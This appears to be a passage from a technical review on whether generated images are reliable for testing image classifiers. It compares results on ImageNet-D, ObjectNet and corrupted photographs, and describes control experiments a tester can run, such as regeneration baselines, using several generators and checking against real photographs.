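Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to do better on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images chosen because classifiers fail on them. A comparison with ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, is more informative. VGG19 and a version of CLIP had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (62.8% and 62.5%), but CLIP did better on both ObjectNet (42.9% to VGG19's 27.2%) and ImageNet-D (22.0% to 10.3%). CLIP's advantage on the generated images therefore also appeared on ObjectNet's real photographs, though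 not on ImageNet.

The generated images were much less useful for comparing similar models. Three versions of CLIP all scored about 22% on ImageNet-D, although their ObjectNet scores ranged from 42.9% to 54.9%. The images may also have been somewhat easier for CLIP because Stable Diffusion, which produced them, uses a text component related to CLIP.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) addresses a related question about altered photographs. It compares how accurately networks label every pixel of a scene in photographs with damage added by software, such as blur and noise, and in photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlation between the two was 0.78 to 0.86 when accuracy was averaged over classes, and 0.69 to 0.77 when it was averaged over all pixels. The altered images began as real photographs, so the agreement may be weaker for images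 that a generator made from scratch.

### Controls for a tester

One way to find out whether the generator is causing the failures is to regenerate real photographs without asking for any change and use the copies as a baseline. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of the originals wrong, 14% of the copies, and 22% of the versions with added snow. Regeneration then accounts for about 4 points and the snow for another 8. A tester who compared the snowy versions only with the originals would attribute all 12 points to the snow. Prabhu and colleagues did this kind of check for their edited photographs and found that regeneration alone hardly affected accuracy.

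The copies have to go through the same process as the test images. Passing a photograph through an encoder and decoder, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues did, reveals the decoder's traces but not those of the denoising network. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) describes copies that pass through the diffusion process. Its copies of CIFAR-10 images differed measurably from the originals but had almost the same effect on a classifier. That may not hold for another generator or for larger images. A large edit can also leave more traces than a plain copy, so it helps to include a harmless edit of similar size, such as replacing one ordinary background with another.

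Another control is to repeat the test with several generators. If a classifier fails on snowy dogs from one generator but not from three others, that generator's pictures are the likely cause. Failure on pictures from all four is only limited evidence that the classifier would fail on real ones, because generators can share traces. Khan and colleagues' detectors still recognised most pictures from a generator they had not been trained on. Generators trained on similar collections can also have the same gaps, so it is best to choose ones with different designs and training data.

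The most direct control is to test the classifier on real photographs with the suspected feature and on similar ones without it. Vendrow and colleagues did this on a small scale with photographs of a plate with and without food. The set can be small if the fault is serious. Suppose a classifier normally misclassifies 5% of dogs but misclassifies 30% of generated dogs in snow. If it also misclassifies 15 out of 50 real dogs in snow, its true error rate on real dogs in snow is probably between 19% and 44%, well above 5%. Fifty photographs would not be enough to confirm a rise from 5% to 8%.

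The photographs should come from the same cameras and places as far as possible, because a difference in picture quality could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of snow. Some conditions, such as a child running in front of a car, are too rare or dangerous to photograph on demand, so a tester has to rely on regenerated copies and on agreement between generators.
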